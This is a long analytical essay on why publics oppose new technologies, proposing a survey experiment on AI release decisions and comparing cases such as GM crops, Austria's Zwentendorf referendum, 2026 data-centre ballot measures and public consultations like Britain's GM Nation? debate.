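Economists have planned a study that comes closer to varying who develops the AI. An entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists record experiments before they analyse them, describes a survey in which American adults choose between imaginary AI assistants. The provider, performance, conditions of access and monthly fee vary at random, and some people can choose a public assistant while others can't. This could show how much more people would pay for a public assistant than a private one. But people may buy a product they would vote to restrict, as the earlier example of the copywriters showed. Choosing an assistant is also different from deciding whether anyone should deploy one.

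A more decisive experiment would describe the same AI system to everyone, with the same abilities, price and release date. The system might do most office work as well as a skilled professional. Three facts would vary independently: whether the developer is a large private company or a national public laboratory, whether independent inspectors put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% or 0.5%, and whether the head of the organisation decided alone to release the system or Congress voted to allow it. Each person would read only one of the eight resulting versions.

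Respondents would say yes or no to the release instead of choosing between two versions, so that those who reject AI from any developer can say so. The vote in Congress has to be binding, because a company that only asks for feedback, as in one existing experiment, is consulting the public and not seeking authorisation. The vote also has to be varied separately from the developer, because a public laboratory whose director acts alone has not asked the public either.

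The next table shows what each view predicts. The numbers are invented, and each row after the first changes one fact from the first.

| Share who would allow the release | If risk is the main objection | If companies are the main objection | If the lack of a vote is the main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, 2% risk, no vote | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Same, but 0.5% risk | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| Same, but public laboratory | 33% | 60% | 33% |
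| Same, but Congress voted for it | 33% | 33% | 60% |

Real results would probably be less tidy, since many people have more than one objection. But the size of each increase would still show how many people that objection had kept from supporting the deployment.

The version with the public laboratory, the lower risk and the vote would be just as informative. People who still said no would have few reasons other than the technology itself, its pace or wanting even lower risk. About half of all respondents would still refuse in the hypothetical country described at the start where 50% of the population rejected the technology, compared with only 14% in the other country. A researcher could separate pace from the other reasons by also varying the release date, which would double the number of versions to 16.

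People who think public opposition is a poor guide would instead predict that the answers mean very little. To check this, the researcher could ask the same people about the same version a month later. If 90% gave the same answer, most of them would have fairly settled opinions. If only 55% did, their answers would be little more consistent than coin tosses, which would match half the time. The researcher could also vary an irrelevant detail, such as the system's name. If changing the name affected as many answers as the vote in Congress did, it would be hard to argue that people cared much about authorisation.

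### When one change depends on another

The effects may not add up. Suppose people don't believe safety figures when a private company is in charge, even figures from independent inspectors. Lowering the risk would then win few supporters for the company but many for the public laboratory. Researchers call it an interaction when the effect of one feature depends on another. The table compares two invented results, one without an interaction and one with.

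| Share who would allow the release | No interaction: 2% risk | No interaction: 0.5% risk | Interaction: 2% risk | Interaction: 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 25% | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Public laboratory | 45% | 60% | 40% | 65% |

Without the interaction, lowering the risk adds 15 points for either developer. With the interaction, it adds 5 points for the company and 25 for the laboratory. The marginal means are the same in both cases (32.5% for the company, 52.5% for the laboratory, 35% for the higher risk and 50% for the lower), so a researcher who reported only those means would miss the difference.

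Without the interaction, a company that made its system safer could expect to win over 15% of the public. With it, the same effort would win over only 5%, and the company would have to become more believable before it could win over more. The interaction would also mean that people object to the risk mainly when a company describes it, so the question of whether they object to the risk or to the developer would have no single answer.

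The effect of a vote in Congress could also depend on who the developer is. In a hypothetical survey, a vote might raise support for a company's system from 30% to 55%, but for a public laboratory's system only from 50% to 55%. People might think that a public laboratory already acts on their behalf, so a vote adds little. Or they might see the vote mainly as a check on people they distrust. Someone who objects only to the lack of authorisation should want the vote in both cases, because a laboratory director is no more entitled than a chief executive to impose a risk on everyone.

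Another comparison would show how much of the distrust of companies comes from beliefs about safety. Half the respondents would read the inspectors' risk figure, which is the same for the company and the public laboratory, and half would read no figure. Suppose support for the public laboratory is 20 points higher than for the company among people who have to guess the risk, but only 8 points higher among those who read the figure. Then 12 of the 20 points came from the assumption that a company's system would be more dangerous. The other 8 would reflect other complaints about companies, such as who gets the profits. This works only if people believe the figure, so the researcher should ask them afterwards how dangerous they think the system is.

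The experiment would need a large sample. With 4,000 people, 2,000 would read about each developer, and the margin of error on the difference between developers would be about 3 points. An interaction compares two differences, each based on half as many people, so its margin of error would be about 6 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take four times as many people, or 16,000, slightly more than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed in all seven countries.

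## What opponents of crops, reactors and data centres objected to

Nobody has tested whether opposition to a frontier AI system changes when a different developer takes it over, but different kinds of developers have built other disputed technologies. Private companies and university scientists have both made genetically modified organisms. Public utilities have built nuclear reactors, and a public university is planning a computing centre much like those that technology companies build. In each dispute, we can look at whether opposition changed when the developer, the benefit or the location did.

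These people were reacting to real products, which is an advantage over surveys about imaginary ones. But the differences between cases weren't randomly assigned, and several things usually changed at once, so comparing cases can rule out a simple explanation more easily than it can prove one.

### What Europeans asked about genetically modified food

In 1996, European food manufacturers began to use American soya that Monsanto had genetically modified to survive its weedkiller. The soya went into many ordinary products, mostly without a label saying so. Two years later, researchers in the PABE project, which the European Commission funded, began studying what ordinary people thought of such food.

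*Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) describes 55 focus groups, or guided small-group discussions. The researchers held eleven each in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom between September 1998 and October 1999. They chose groups they expected to disagree, and recruited some participants through organic and health food shops. To their surprise, nearly the same arguments came up in every group and country. The table lists the main questions, shortened and sorted by subject.

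| Subject | What participants asked |
|---|---|
| Need and benefit | Why do we need GM food? Who will benefit from it? |
| Consent | Who decided to develop it? Why did nobody tell us before it reached our food? Why can't we choose? |
| Control | Are regulators strong enough to stand up to large companies? Will people follow the rules in practice? |
| Uncertainty | Has anyone assessed the long-term effects? If something goes wrong, who will put it right and who will answer for it? |

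Few of these questions are about genes. Most of them would fit easily among the spoken complaints about AI that Slingshot Strategies collected.

Participants assumed that nobody could foresee every effect of a new crop, and they didn't ask for zero risk. They wanted a good reason to accept the uncertainty. They saw one for medicines, because a patient may have no other treatment, but not for new crops, because European shops were already full of food. One participant said that if tomatoes would die out without genetic modification, people would say "well, OK, let's try it". In the terms of the earlier bet, they thought b was close to zero. They also expected biotechnology companies and food manufacturers to get most of the benefit, while everyone would share the risk.

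Participants complained that they had no control over whether they ate GM food. Patients can refuse a medicine or stop taking it once a doctor has explained its side effects, but shoppers couldn't refuse GM soya because they didn't know which foods contained it. Participants wanted labels partly so that they could boycott the products and send the manufacturers a message about things other than health. Many also objected to the pace, because GM food seemed to have gone straight from the laboratory to the world market.

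Most accepted that companies pursue profit, provided that governments keep them in check, but they were annoyed when companies claimed to be feeding the world's poor. They also distrusted governments to keep companies in check. Their usual example was BSE, or mad cow disease, because officials had kept reassuring the public about beef until the harm was obvious.

Participants objected partly to the technology itself. They worried more when scientists moved genes between distant kinds of organism, and most of all when scientists put human genes into plants or animals. In most of the countries, people also called GM food unnatural. They would have had these objections to a public laboratory too. According to Inf'OGM's *EUROPE* (2002), Brian Wynne, one of the project's leaders, concluded that the conflict came from how institutions handle such questions and not from the technology, which goes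 a little too far.

The 55 focus group discussions can show how people reason, but not how common each concern was, such as what share of Europeans cared mainly about need. Participants may also have picked up arguments from each other.

### Campaigners and the general public

Activists who tore up GM crops got far more attention than shoppers with mild doubts, so it is easy to confuse the two. Participants in the PABE groups kept some distance from environmental organisations. They were glad somebody asked awkward questions, but they expected campaigners to exaggerate. Some in France and Germany thought destroying crops was unnecessarily violent, while others felt critics could no longer get a hearing any other way.

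Marris and colleagues also found that people's arguments hardly changed over the 13 months of the study, although the dispute became much louder in Britain and France. People in countries where it was quieter gave much the same reasons. So campaigners probably didn't create the public's doubts, though they may have turned them into a political force. The British government later used its 2003 GM Nation? debate to try to hear from people outside the campaign groups.

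### Insulin, papaya and Golden Rice

*Biotechnology and the European public* reports a November 1999 survey in which opposition to GM food was widespread in much of Europe, while attitudes to medical uses were still positive. The best-known medical example is insulin from engineered bacteria, which diabetics have used since 1982. Two private companies, Genentech and Eli Lilly, brought it to market with little opposition.

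Golden Rice had a more charitable purpose but met much more resistance. The biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, who worked at universities in Switzerland and Germany, added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds many children in poor countries. The Swiss government, the European Union and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for much of the research, and poor farmers were to pay nothing extra for the seed.

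Greenpeace campaigned against the rice for years, and in 2013 protesters destroyed a trial field in the Philippines. The Philippine government approved commercial planting in 2021, but in 2024 an appeals court revoked the permits after a farmers' network, Greenpeace and others petitioned it. Scientists at Cornell University and the University of Hawaii developed a third product, a papaya resistant to a virus that was ruining Hawaii's growers. The growers planted the new trees eagerly from 1998.

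| Product | Developer | Main benefit promised | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Private companies | A reliable supply for diabetics | Little |
| Herbicide-tolerant soya | Private company | Easier weed control for farmers | Strong in Europe |
| Virus-resistant papaya | University scientists | Saving Hawaii's papaya crop | Little at first |
| Golden Rice | University scientists and a non-profit institute | Less blindness among poor children | Strong, mainly from campaign groups |

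A private company made one of the two products that met little opposition and one of the two that met a lot. If people objected to genetic modification mainly because companies profit from it, insulin would have met more opposition than Golden Rice. The papaya case resembles that of the dying tomatoes, and growers reacted much as the focus group participant predicted.

A simple theory about need doesn't explain the opposition to Golden Rice, though. Supporters said it could prevent blindness in children, but opponents replied that vegetables and vitamin capsules would solve the same problem, and that the rice would open the way for other GM crops. Some also believed industry was behind it, because the agrochemical company Syngenta held the commercial rights. The PABE groups, who were shown Golden Rice as one of their examples, thought public research institutions would be better at developing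 crops for poor countries. But they believed private companies dominated the research, so a public developer could reassure them only if they knew it was public and believed it.

Insulin and Golden Rice also differ in ways unrelated to ownership. Manufacturers grow the bacteria that make insulin in closed tanks, while rice grows in open fields and can mix with other crops. Diabetics decide whether to inject insulin, but a staple food may reach people who never chose it. Insulin may also have met less opposition because few people knew it was genetically modified. Marris and colleagues found that few of their participants knew GM medicines were already on sale, unless they had diabetes or were close to someone who did.

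Location mattered even for insulin. Residents and Green politicians in Frankfurt fought a plant where the chemical company Hoechst planned to make insulin, and production started only in 1998, more than a decade after the company applied for permission. Meanwhile, German diabetics could inject imported insulin that foreign companies made in much the same way.

It is also unclear how many people opposed Golden Rice, since a few petitioners can bring a court case and a small group can destroy a field. The comparison shows that a public developer with a good cause can still meet determined opposition, but it doesn't show that most Filipinos wanted to stop the rice.

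### Austria's vote on a public nuclear plant

A vote can show more clearly than a protest how common an objection is. In 1978, Austrians voted on whether to open a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* names GKT as the owner. Austria had nationalised its electricity industry in 1947, and GKT belonged to the national and provincial power companies. A private German firm had supplied the reactor, but no private owner would have profited from running it.

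Austria's Zwentendorf nuclear plant already had every permit it needed, according to *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP*, by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE. PLAGE recalls that the strongest argument for opening the plant was that the country couldn't waste the money spent on it. But voters rejected the opening by 1,606,308 to 1,576,839, according to *The year 1978*, on the power station's website. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month. The owners gave up in 1985 and began to sell off the fuel and parts. *After the referendum*, on the same website, puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion.

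Large-scale opposition therefore doesn't require private ownership. The 1.6 million people who voted no can't all have been objecting to a company's profits. People rate nuclear power very high on dread, and public ownership doesn't make an accident less frightening.

However, some people based their vote on their opinion of the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, rather than on the plant. His Social Democrats backed the plant, while the opposition People's Party had withdrawn its support in 1977, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. During the campaign, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost. Members of the People's Party then campaigned especially hard against the plant, the House of Austrian History reports.

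The no side won by 29,469 votes, so the plant would have opened if 14,735 of its voters, fewer than one in a hundred, had voted yes instead. If that many no voters wanted nuclear power and were only trying to get rid of Kreisky, they decided the result. Others must have voted yes out of loyalty to him or because the money had already been spent, so most voters could have been either for or against nuclear power.

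The market research firm GfK's *The Austrian nuclear power referendum* (1980) calls the result a surprise and notes that a general election followed a few months later. Kreisky won it with more than half the vote. Many Austrians evidently voted against his power station but for his government, so they weren't simply opposing whoever was in charge.

The referendum can't show that ownership made no difference, because Austria had no private nuclear plant to vote on for comparison. A private owner might have lost by 20 points instead of one. The referendum does show that a dispute can continue after a binding vote. Supporters of nuclear power kept trying to reopen the question until the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986.

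### Opinion after accidents and energy shortages

People's views on nuclear power have changed several times since then, mostly without any change in who owns the plants. In June 2011, three months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, about 94% of voters in an Italian referendum rejected a return to nuclear power. That same month, the German parliament decided to close the country's last reactors by the end of 2022.

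After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut its gas supplies to Germany, the German government kept the last three reactors open a few months longer. When they closed in April 2023, 59% of Germans in an infratest dimap poll said ending nuclear power was the wrong decision, and 34% said it was right. The reactors were no safer than before, but electricity and gas had become expensive, and Germans could see more clearly what they would lose by closing them.

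American opinion followed a similar course. Gallup found that 62% of adults favoured nuclear energy in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. The low point came five years after Fukushima, when fuel was cheap, so the accident alone can't explain it. Much of the opposition seems to have depended on how much people thought they needed the electricity. The PABE participants' first question about GM food was also whether it was needed.

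As energy prices changed, concern about climate change also grew, and a new generation of adults had no memory of Chernobyl. These figures suggest that opposition can fade when the benefits become more obvious. But they concern a technology that had been running for decades, so they provide little evidence about how people judge a technology before they have any experience of it.

### What American voters did to data centres

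Americans have never had a national vote on AI, but many have voted on data centres. Electricity bills became a major issue in Georgia in 2025, when Democrats won two seats on the state's utility commission. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that they won a third seat a year later, which gave them control. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits in all six local ballot measures on data centres decided before November 2026.

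Many more places voted on 3 November. Bonatesta counts 41 local measures and says limits won in 40. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, a pollster's newsletter, uses a longer list and counts 46 wins out of 47. About 260,000 people voted on these 47 measures, and 73% voted for limits.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Financial guarantee before a tax break | 1 | 87% |
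| Advisory votes on data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary bans | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rules that don't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

The last row fits poorly with the view that people mainly want to be asked, because voters were much keener to stop data centres than to give themselves a say in future decisions. In Grove City, Ohio, only 55% voted to require public approval for large developments. In Harwood, North Dakota, the one place where the restrictive side lost, about 75% rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing.

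There were only five such measures, though, and they also covered other kinds of development. A voter in Harwood may have wanted to keep out data centres without hindering a local factory. Different towns also voted on the different types of measure, and four of the six votes on particular projects took place in Wilmington, Ohio.

In February, Wilmington's elected council rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but in November about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezoning. This counts against the argument that people have already consented to whatever their representatives allow, at least when they can vote on the decision directly.

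Places that welcome data centres have little reason to hold a vote on them, so the ballot results alone could exaggerate the opposition. The exit polls suggest they didn't exaggerate it much. In both the NBC and CBS polls that Lundry cites, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community. In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans were opposed.

### Distance and electricity bills

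In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 40% supported building data centres across the country and 40% opposed it, Lundry reports. Opposition rose to 52% for data centres in New Jersey and 65% for one in the respondent's own town. The technology and the companies were the same in all three questions, so at least 25% of these voters, or nearly four in ten of the local opponents, objected to the location and not to data centres in general.

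The prospect of higher energy bills has a similar effect. RealClearPolling reports a poll for Politico in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell by more than a third, to 23%, if their energy bills would rise by $5 a month, and to 12% if they would rise by $50.

The drop from 37% to 23% may understate the importance of bills, because many people already assume that a data centre will raise them. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected higher bills. Suppose half of the people who answered the first question assumed an increase, and 23% of them supported the data centre, while the other half assumed no increase, and 51% of them supported it. Overall support would match the 37% found in that question, but the increase would have reduced support by 28 points, twice the apparent 14.

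A company could remove this objection fairly cheaply. In a county with 100,000 households, $5 a month per household comes to $6 million a year, which is little compared with a billion-dollar data centre. But a promise to pay wouldn't work if residents didn't believe it, and the Politico poll doesn't show how many opponents would change their minds if their bills went down.

Some of the anger about bills may also be anger at the data centres' owners. A family might pay $5 a month towards a hospital's electricity without complaint but resent paying it for one of the world's richest companies. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that people in rural Texas saw officials closing schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers". The state's tax break for data centres may soon cost $3.3 billion. To separate the two complaints, a pollster would have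 to ask about the same $5 charge and vary who receives the electricity.

Only one measure in Lundry's count was about financial terms. In Perry, Ohio, 87% voted to make developers of the largest data centres provide a financial guarantee before getting certain tax breaks. That was higher than the average for any other type of measure, although the rule would still let companies build. People who hate data centres and people who want a better deal could both vote for it, so the result doesn't measure the size of either group.

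### How many opponents have AI in mind?

When the polling firm TrueDot asked voters in October what worried them about data centres, 23% named higher electricity bills. Another 15% named harm from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. About half gave a reason that would apply to any factory that used as much power and water. OpenAI paid for this poll and would presumably prefer people to worry about bills than about AI, but the Politico poll found a similar pattern, with 29% most concerned about electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job losses from AI.

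Reporters heard similar complaints. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists water, electricity, land, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on the local grid. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility costs and pollution. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, instead describes the results as voters fighting back against "tech oligarchs". All three were explaining the same election, and the ballots did not record why people voted as they did.

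Some politicians treat data centres and AI as one issue. Common Dreams quotes William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, who called for a pause on both data centres and AI development. He thought that even a 5% chance of a disaster, such as a rogue AI system wrecking the economy, was too high, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would not slow down while they were competing. A resident who shares his view may vote against a local data centre because it is the only part of the AI industry they can influence.

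People who oppose data centres mainly because of AI are probably a minority of the opponents. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose sharply during 2026 while expectations of harm from AI barely moved. If fear of AI had been driving the opposition, both should have risen. Around one in seven opponents may be thinking mainly of AI, if TrueDot's figure is roughly right. The opponents' 46 local victories are therefore weak evidence of opposition to OpenAI.

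TrueDot also found that 28% said "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, while 23% said the data centres themselves had. This supports the view that people want a say, though the complaint is more about politicians than companies.

### The effect on the 2026 elections

Candidates clearly thought that opposing data centres would win votes. Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won a Senate seat by about five points. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. Political groups with money from AI investors spent millions on the other side, but Ruddock judged that they gained little from it.

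The number of votes the issue moved is harder to estimate. Democrats gained seats in 54 state legislative chambers across 33 states, according to Bonatesta, so a national swing alone may explain these candidates' victories. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

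The size of the effect also depends heavily on the question. In the NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In TrueDot's poll, 3% named data centres as their most important issue. TrueDot also split its sample at random. It asked one half directly how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether the issue had influenced them at all, and only 33% said it had. Lundry concludes that data centres were a real issue but not the main one, and that voters used them to protest against the cost of living. This seems about right for the candidates' races, where people had many other issues to vote on. The local measures were about data centres alone, and the opposition they showed did not depend on a pollster's wording.

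### A public university in the same position

Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, offers the best test of whether opponents care who owns a project. The University of Michigan, a public university, is planning a $1.25 billion computing centre there with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. According to Giella (2026), in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*, the university wants the facility for research in medicine, energy, engineering and national security, and denies that it is a data centre.

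Residents call the University of Michigan's planned computing centre in Ypsilanti Township a data centre, and have protested for months. Native American tribes have raised concerns about burial sites, noise, water and electricity. In September, a university representative spoke of "enormous distrust" in the community (Allnutt, 2026, *University of Michigan's Ypsilanti Township computing center plans meet with anger*). Local officials complained that too many details were secret (Gardner, 2026, *U-M affirms Ypsilanti $1.2B computing center site; township officials vow fight*).

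These are much the same complaints that private developers hear, although no shareholder will profit from owning the centre. University researchers were the most trusted AI developers in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, but general trust in universities evidently doesn't stop people from objecting when a university wants to build something large next to them.

The case is an imperfect comparison with private data centres. The laboratory has confirmed that it would use the centre for nuclear weapons research, which gives people a reason to object that wouldn't apply to a Google data centre. The university is also exempt from local zoning rules and property tax, whereas a private company would normally need the township's permission and would pay tax there. In these respects, the public developer is less accountable to local people than a private one would be. Residents may also have turned against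 all data centres after reading about private ones.

Money hasn't settled the dispute so far. The university promised the area $5 million over five years, or 0.4% of the project's cost. Township officials replied that they didn't want its community benefits and would use every legal means to stop the project (Allnutt 2026, *‘We don't want your community benefits’*). A much larger offer might have had more effect, but the officials also objected to how the university had made its decision. State representative Jimmie Wilson said it had quietly bought the land without consulting local leaders or residents.

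In November the university's governing board approved the construction money by seven votes to one. Voters across Michigan elect the board, so the university could argue that elected officials made the decision, but the noise and the demand for up to 650,000 gallons of water a day would fall on one township. The one member who voted no had said in August that the university had failed to talk properly with the people most affected.

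The rule Grove City passed would require residents to approve a private project of this size, because it exceeds the limits on land, power and water. In June, Democrats in the Michigan House proposed ending the university's power to bypass local zoning. That would let the township decide on the project. At the town halls, residents have only been able to complain.

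## Whether consulting the public changes its view

If opponents such as the residents of Ypsilanti Township mainly mind that nobody asked them, a fair consultation before the decision should help. Some people may view the technology more favorably after hearing the arguments. Others may dislike it as much as before but be more willing to accept a decision that went against them.

Consulting people may make them more willing to accept a decision without changing their view of the technology. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 people oppose a new AI system and a company releases it anyway. Without consultation, 150 of the 600 accept the decision. With consultation, 350 accept it, though all 600 still oppose the system. A pollster who asked only whether people supported the system would conclude that the consultation had made no difference. An advertising campaign, on the other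 hand, might reduce the number of opponents to 500 without giving anyone a say.

### Britain's GM Nation? debate

In 2003, Britain held an unusually large public consultation on genetically modified crops. According to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, the government had promised to consider ordinary people's views as well as its expert advisers' before deciding whether farmers could grow the crops commercially. It paid for a national debate called GM Nation?, run by an independent board with members from all sides of the dispute.

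Hagan reports in *Public debate or PR stunt?* that the government's own advisers called the first budget of £250,000 "derisory" and warned that the debate could look like a public relations exercise. The government later doubled the budget. Michael Meacher, who was environment minister until 2003, told the Open University that the government had been mean with money because it didn't want too many people to take part.

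Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), the debate's official evaluators, describe its design in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*. The board first held nine workshops, eight of them with people who had no involvement in the dispute, so that ordinary people could help choose the questions. Then, for six weeks in June and July, anyone could attend one of more than 600 public meetings. Six were large events with professional chairs, and local voluntary groups organised most of the rest. Estimates of total attendance range from 8,000 to 20,000. The board also received more than 36,000 completed questionnaires.

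The board knew that people with strong opinions would be the most likely to turn up, so it recruited 77 other people, chosen to reflect the population, and divided them into ten groups that met in private. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members filled in the same questionnaire both times. Between meetings, they read about GM crops and kept diaries of what they found.

Answers to the open debate's questionnaires were overwhelmingly hostile to GM crops. *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), a page by the campaign group GMWatch that reproduces part of the board's report, shows that in answers to an open question, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain and 2% would accept them in any circumstances. The recruited groups were much less certain. They also didn't want farmers to start growing the crops soon, but they preferred more trials and firm regulation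 to a permanent ban.

### How the recruited groups changed their minds

The recruited groups became more worried about GM food as they learned more. Coghlan (2003), in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, reported that many participants who began undecided turned against it during the two weeks. The board found that the groups became more willing to believe in medical benefits and advantages for poor countries, but more doubtful about the other benefits and more concerned about all the main risks. They also became more convinced that nobody knew enough about the long-term health effects.

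In terms of the earlier bet, these people raised their estimates of both the risk and some of the benefits, and the extra risk mattered more to them. This is evidence against the idea that consultation reduces opposition by informing people. It fits the American polls in which people who knew more about AI saw both more promise and more danger.

The evidence is thin, though. Even if the board had picked its 77 people at random, a percentage based on their answers would have a margin of error of about 11 points. There was also no comparison group that filled in the questionnaire twice without meeting or reading anything in between, so some of the change could have come from that summer's news. And members chose much of their own reading, often second-hand accounts by interested parties. In the experiment with algorithmic bosses, workers' opinions moved up or down depending on which comments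 they read, and members' opinions probably depended on their reading too.

### The dispute over who took part

Biotechnology companies said the open debate had measured campaigners' opinions. Their trade body claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the questionnaires, but McCarthy reported that the board's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this claim. The companies based it on cluster analysis, which groups people by how similar their answers are. But two people who both dislike GM food will end up in the same cluster even if neither has spoken to a campaigner. The board looked for copied text in a random sample of 200 written answers and found only three that matched.

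Opponents didn't need to coordinate to dominate the meetings. Coghlan reported that observers counted five opponents for every person who was neutral or in favour. In a representative survey taken just after the debate, 36% of the public opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*. If 36% of the public were opponents, they must have been about nine times as likely to attend as everyone else. That difference is large but plausible for a weekday evening meeting about crops.

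The evaluators had commissioned this survey and reused the debate's own questions, which makes it possible to see where the volunteers' views were unusual.

| Share who agreed | Debate questionnaires | Representative survey |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers | 14% | 45% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |

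*Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared questionnaires from the open debate with a survey of 1,363 people and found a good deal of ambivalence in the wider public alongside outright opposition. Debate participants and the wider public mostly agreed that the risks were uncertain but disagreed strongly about the benefits, so the debate reflected the British public's worries fairly well but its hopes poorly. This didn't vindicate the companies, since opponents still outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one.

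Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes a letter to the journal *Nature* in which Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend objected to the board using the recruited groups as a check on the open meetings. The organisers then put less weight on that check and stressed that the groups had shown how opinions develop. Ten small groups are much better suited to showing how opinions develop than to checking the results of the meetings.

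### What the government decided

In March 2004, the minister responsible, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that the government would agree in principle to one type of GM maize, under two conditions, and would oppose the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested. Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, shows that she based these decisions on farm trials of how each crop affected wildlife. An opposition MP, John Whittingdale, asked what the point of the public debate had been if the government was going to ignore it. Beckett replied that the advisers who proposed it had never intended "some kind of referendum".

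She was right, since the government had promised only to listen. But many participants had suspected that the decision was already made, and her answer can't have reassured them. Rowe and colleagues concluded that the debate had only a minor influence on policy. Counting weeds and insects in the trials couldn't have answered many of the participants' questions anyway, such as whether Britain needs GM maize or who will profit from it.

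Within weeks, Bayer CropScience, the company behind the maize, abandoned it as "economically non-viable", according to Green Liberal Democrats' *Opportunity for rethink on GM crops*. By mid-April there was no realistic prospect of commercial GM crops in Britain for several years, news that Scientists for Global Responsibility welcomed in *Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK* (2004). Opponents got what they wanted through a company's commercial decision, so it is impossible to know whether the debate would have helped them accept defeat. The best evidence on acceptance is mixed. People in every part of the debate were glad it had taken place, but many of them expected the government to ignore them.

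### Wynne's criticism

Brian Wynne, who helped lead the European focus group study of GM food, argued in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006) that institutions consult people to win back their trust without asking whether their own behaviour caused the mistrust. He thought this problem was more fundamental than small budgets and unrepresentative meetings.

For decades, officials had blamed opposition to new technologies on the public's ignorance of science. In 2000, a House of Lords committee rejected this explanation and recommended dialogue instead. Wynne thought institutions then replaced it with similar explanations. They said people lacked trust, or didn't understand that science can't offer certainty, or hadn't heard about the benefits. In each version, the public lacked something, and the institution could carry on as before once it had supplied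 it.

Wynne accepted that people, including scientists, know little about most sciences, but he rejected the idea that this explained their opposition. His best example is nuclear power in the 1970s. Experts pointed out that the radiation from a normally working plant was less dangerous than driving a car. But people were also worried about waste, nuclear weapons and how many more plants would follow, which a better explanation of radiation could not have addressed. The experts treated these concerns as emotional or unscientific.

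The criticism fits Beckett's decision well but the early workshops less well, because the board did let ordinary people raise need, profit and trust. The government's mistake came later, when it decided mainly on a narrower question. Wynne's argument is also hard to test. If a consultation fails to increase trust, he can say that people saw through it, and if it succeeds, he can say that the institution manipulated them. Even an organiser with selfish motives can learn something useful. For example, a company that holds a public meeting to improve its image may hear about a real fault and fix it.

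A fairer way to judge a consultation is to ask, before it starts, what the organiser will do if most people say no. If the organiser would respond by trying to explain the technology better, Wynne's criticism applies.

### Consultations on AI

Several organisations have since tried more careful ways of consulting the public about AI. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A citizens' assembly is similar but usually meets for longer and ends with written recommendations.

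Meta paid for one of the largest deliberative polls on AI in 2023. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it, recruiting about 1,500 people to reflect the populations of Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They discussed how chatbots should behave. Among the Americans, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by about five points, to just over half. Unlike the British groups, these participants became a little more favourable as they learned more. But they were discussing a product that many people already used, and they all read the same briefing material. Meta remained free to decide what to do with the results. In 2025, several other companies, including Oracle and PayPal, joined Meta in supporting a similar Stanford forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user.

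OpenAI began with a grant programme called "Democratic Inputs to AI", which in May 2023 offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams with ideas for letting the public help set rules for AI systems. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. One of the winners, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should take into account when it advises people on difficult subjects such as abortion. Participants then judged which of the resulting values were wisest. About 89% thought the final result was fair, even if their own value was not chosen.

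This is evidence for the second effect, that people who lose an argument can accept the result of a process they took part in. The evidence is weak because no comparison group had the same result imposed on it. The participants also had little to lose if they disagreed with the advice a chatbot gave a stranger.

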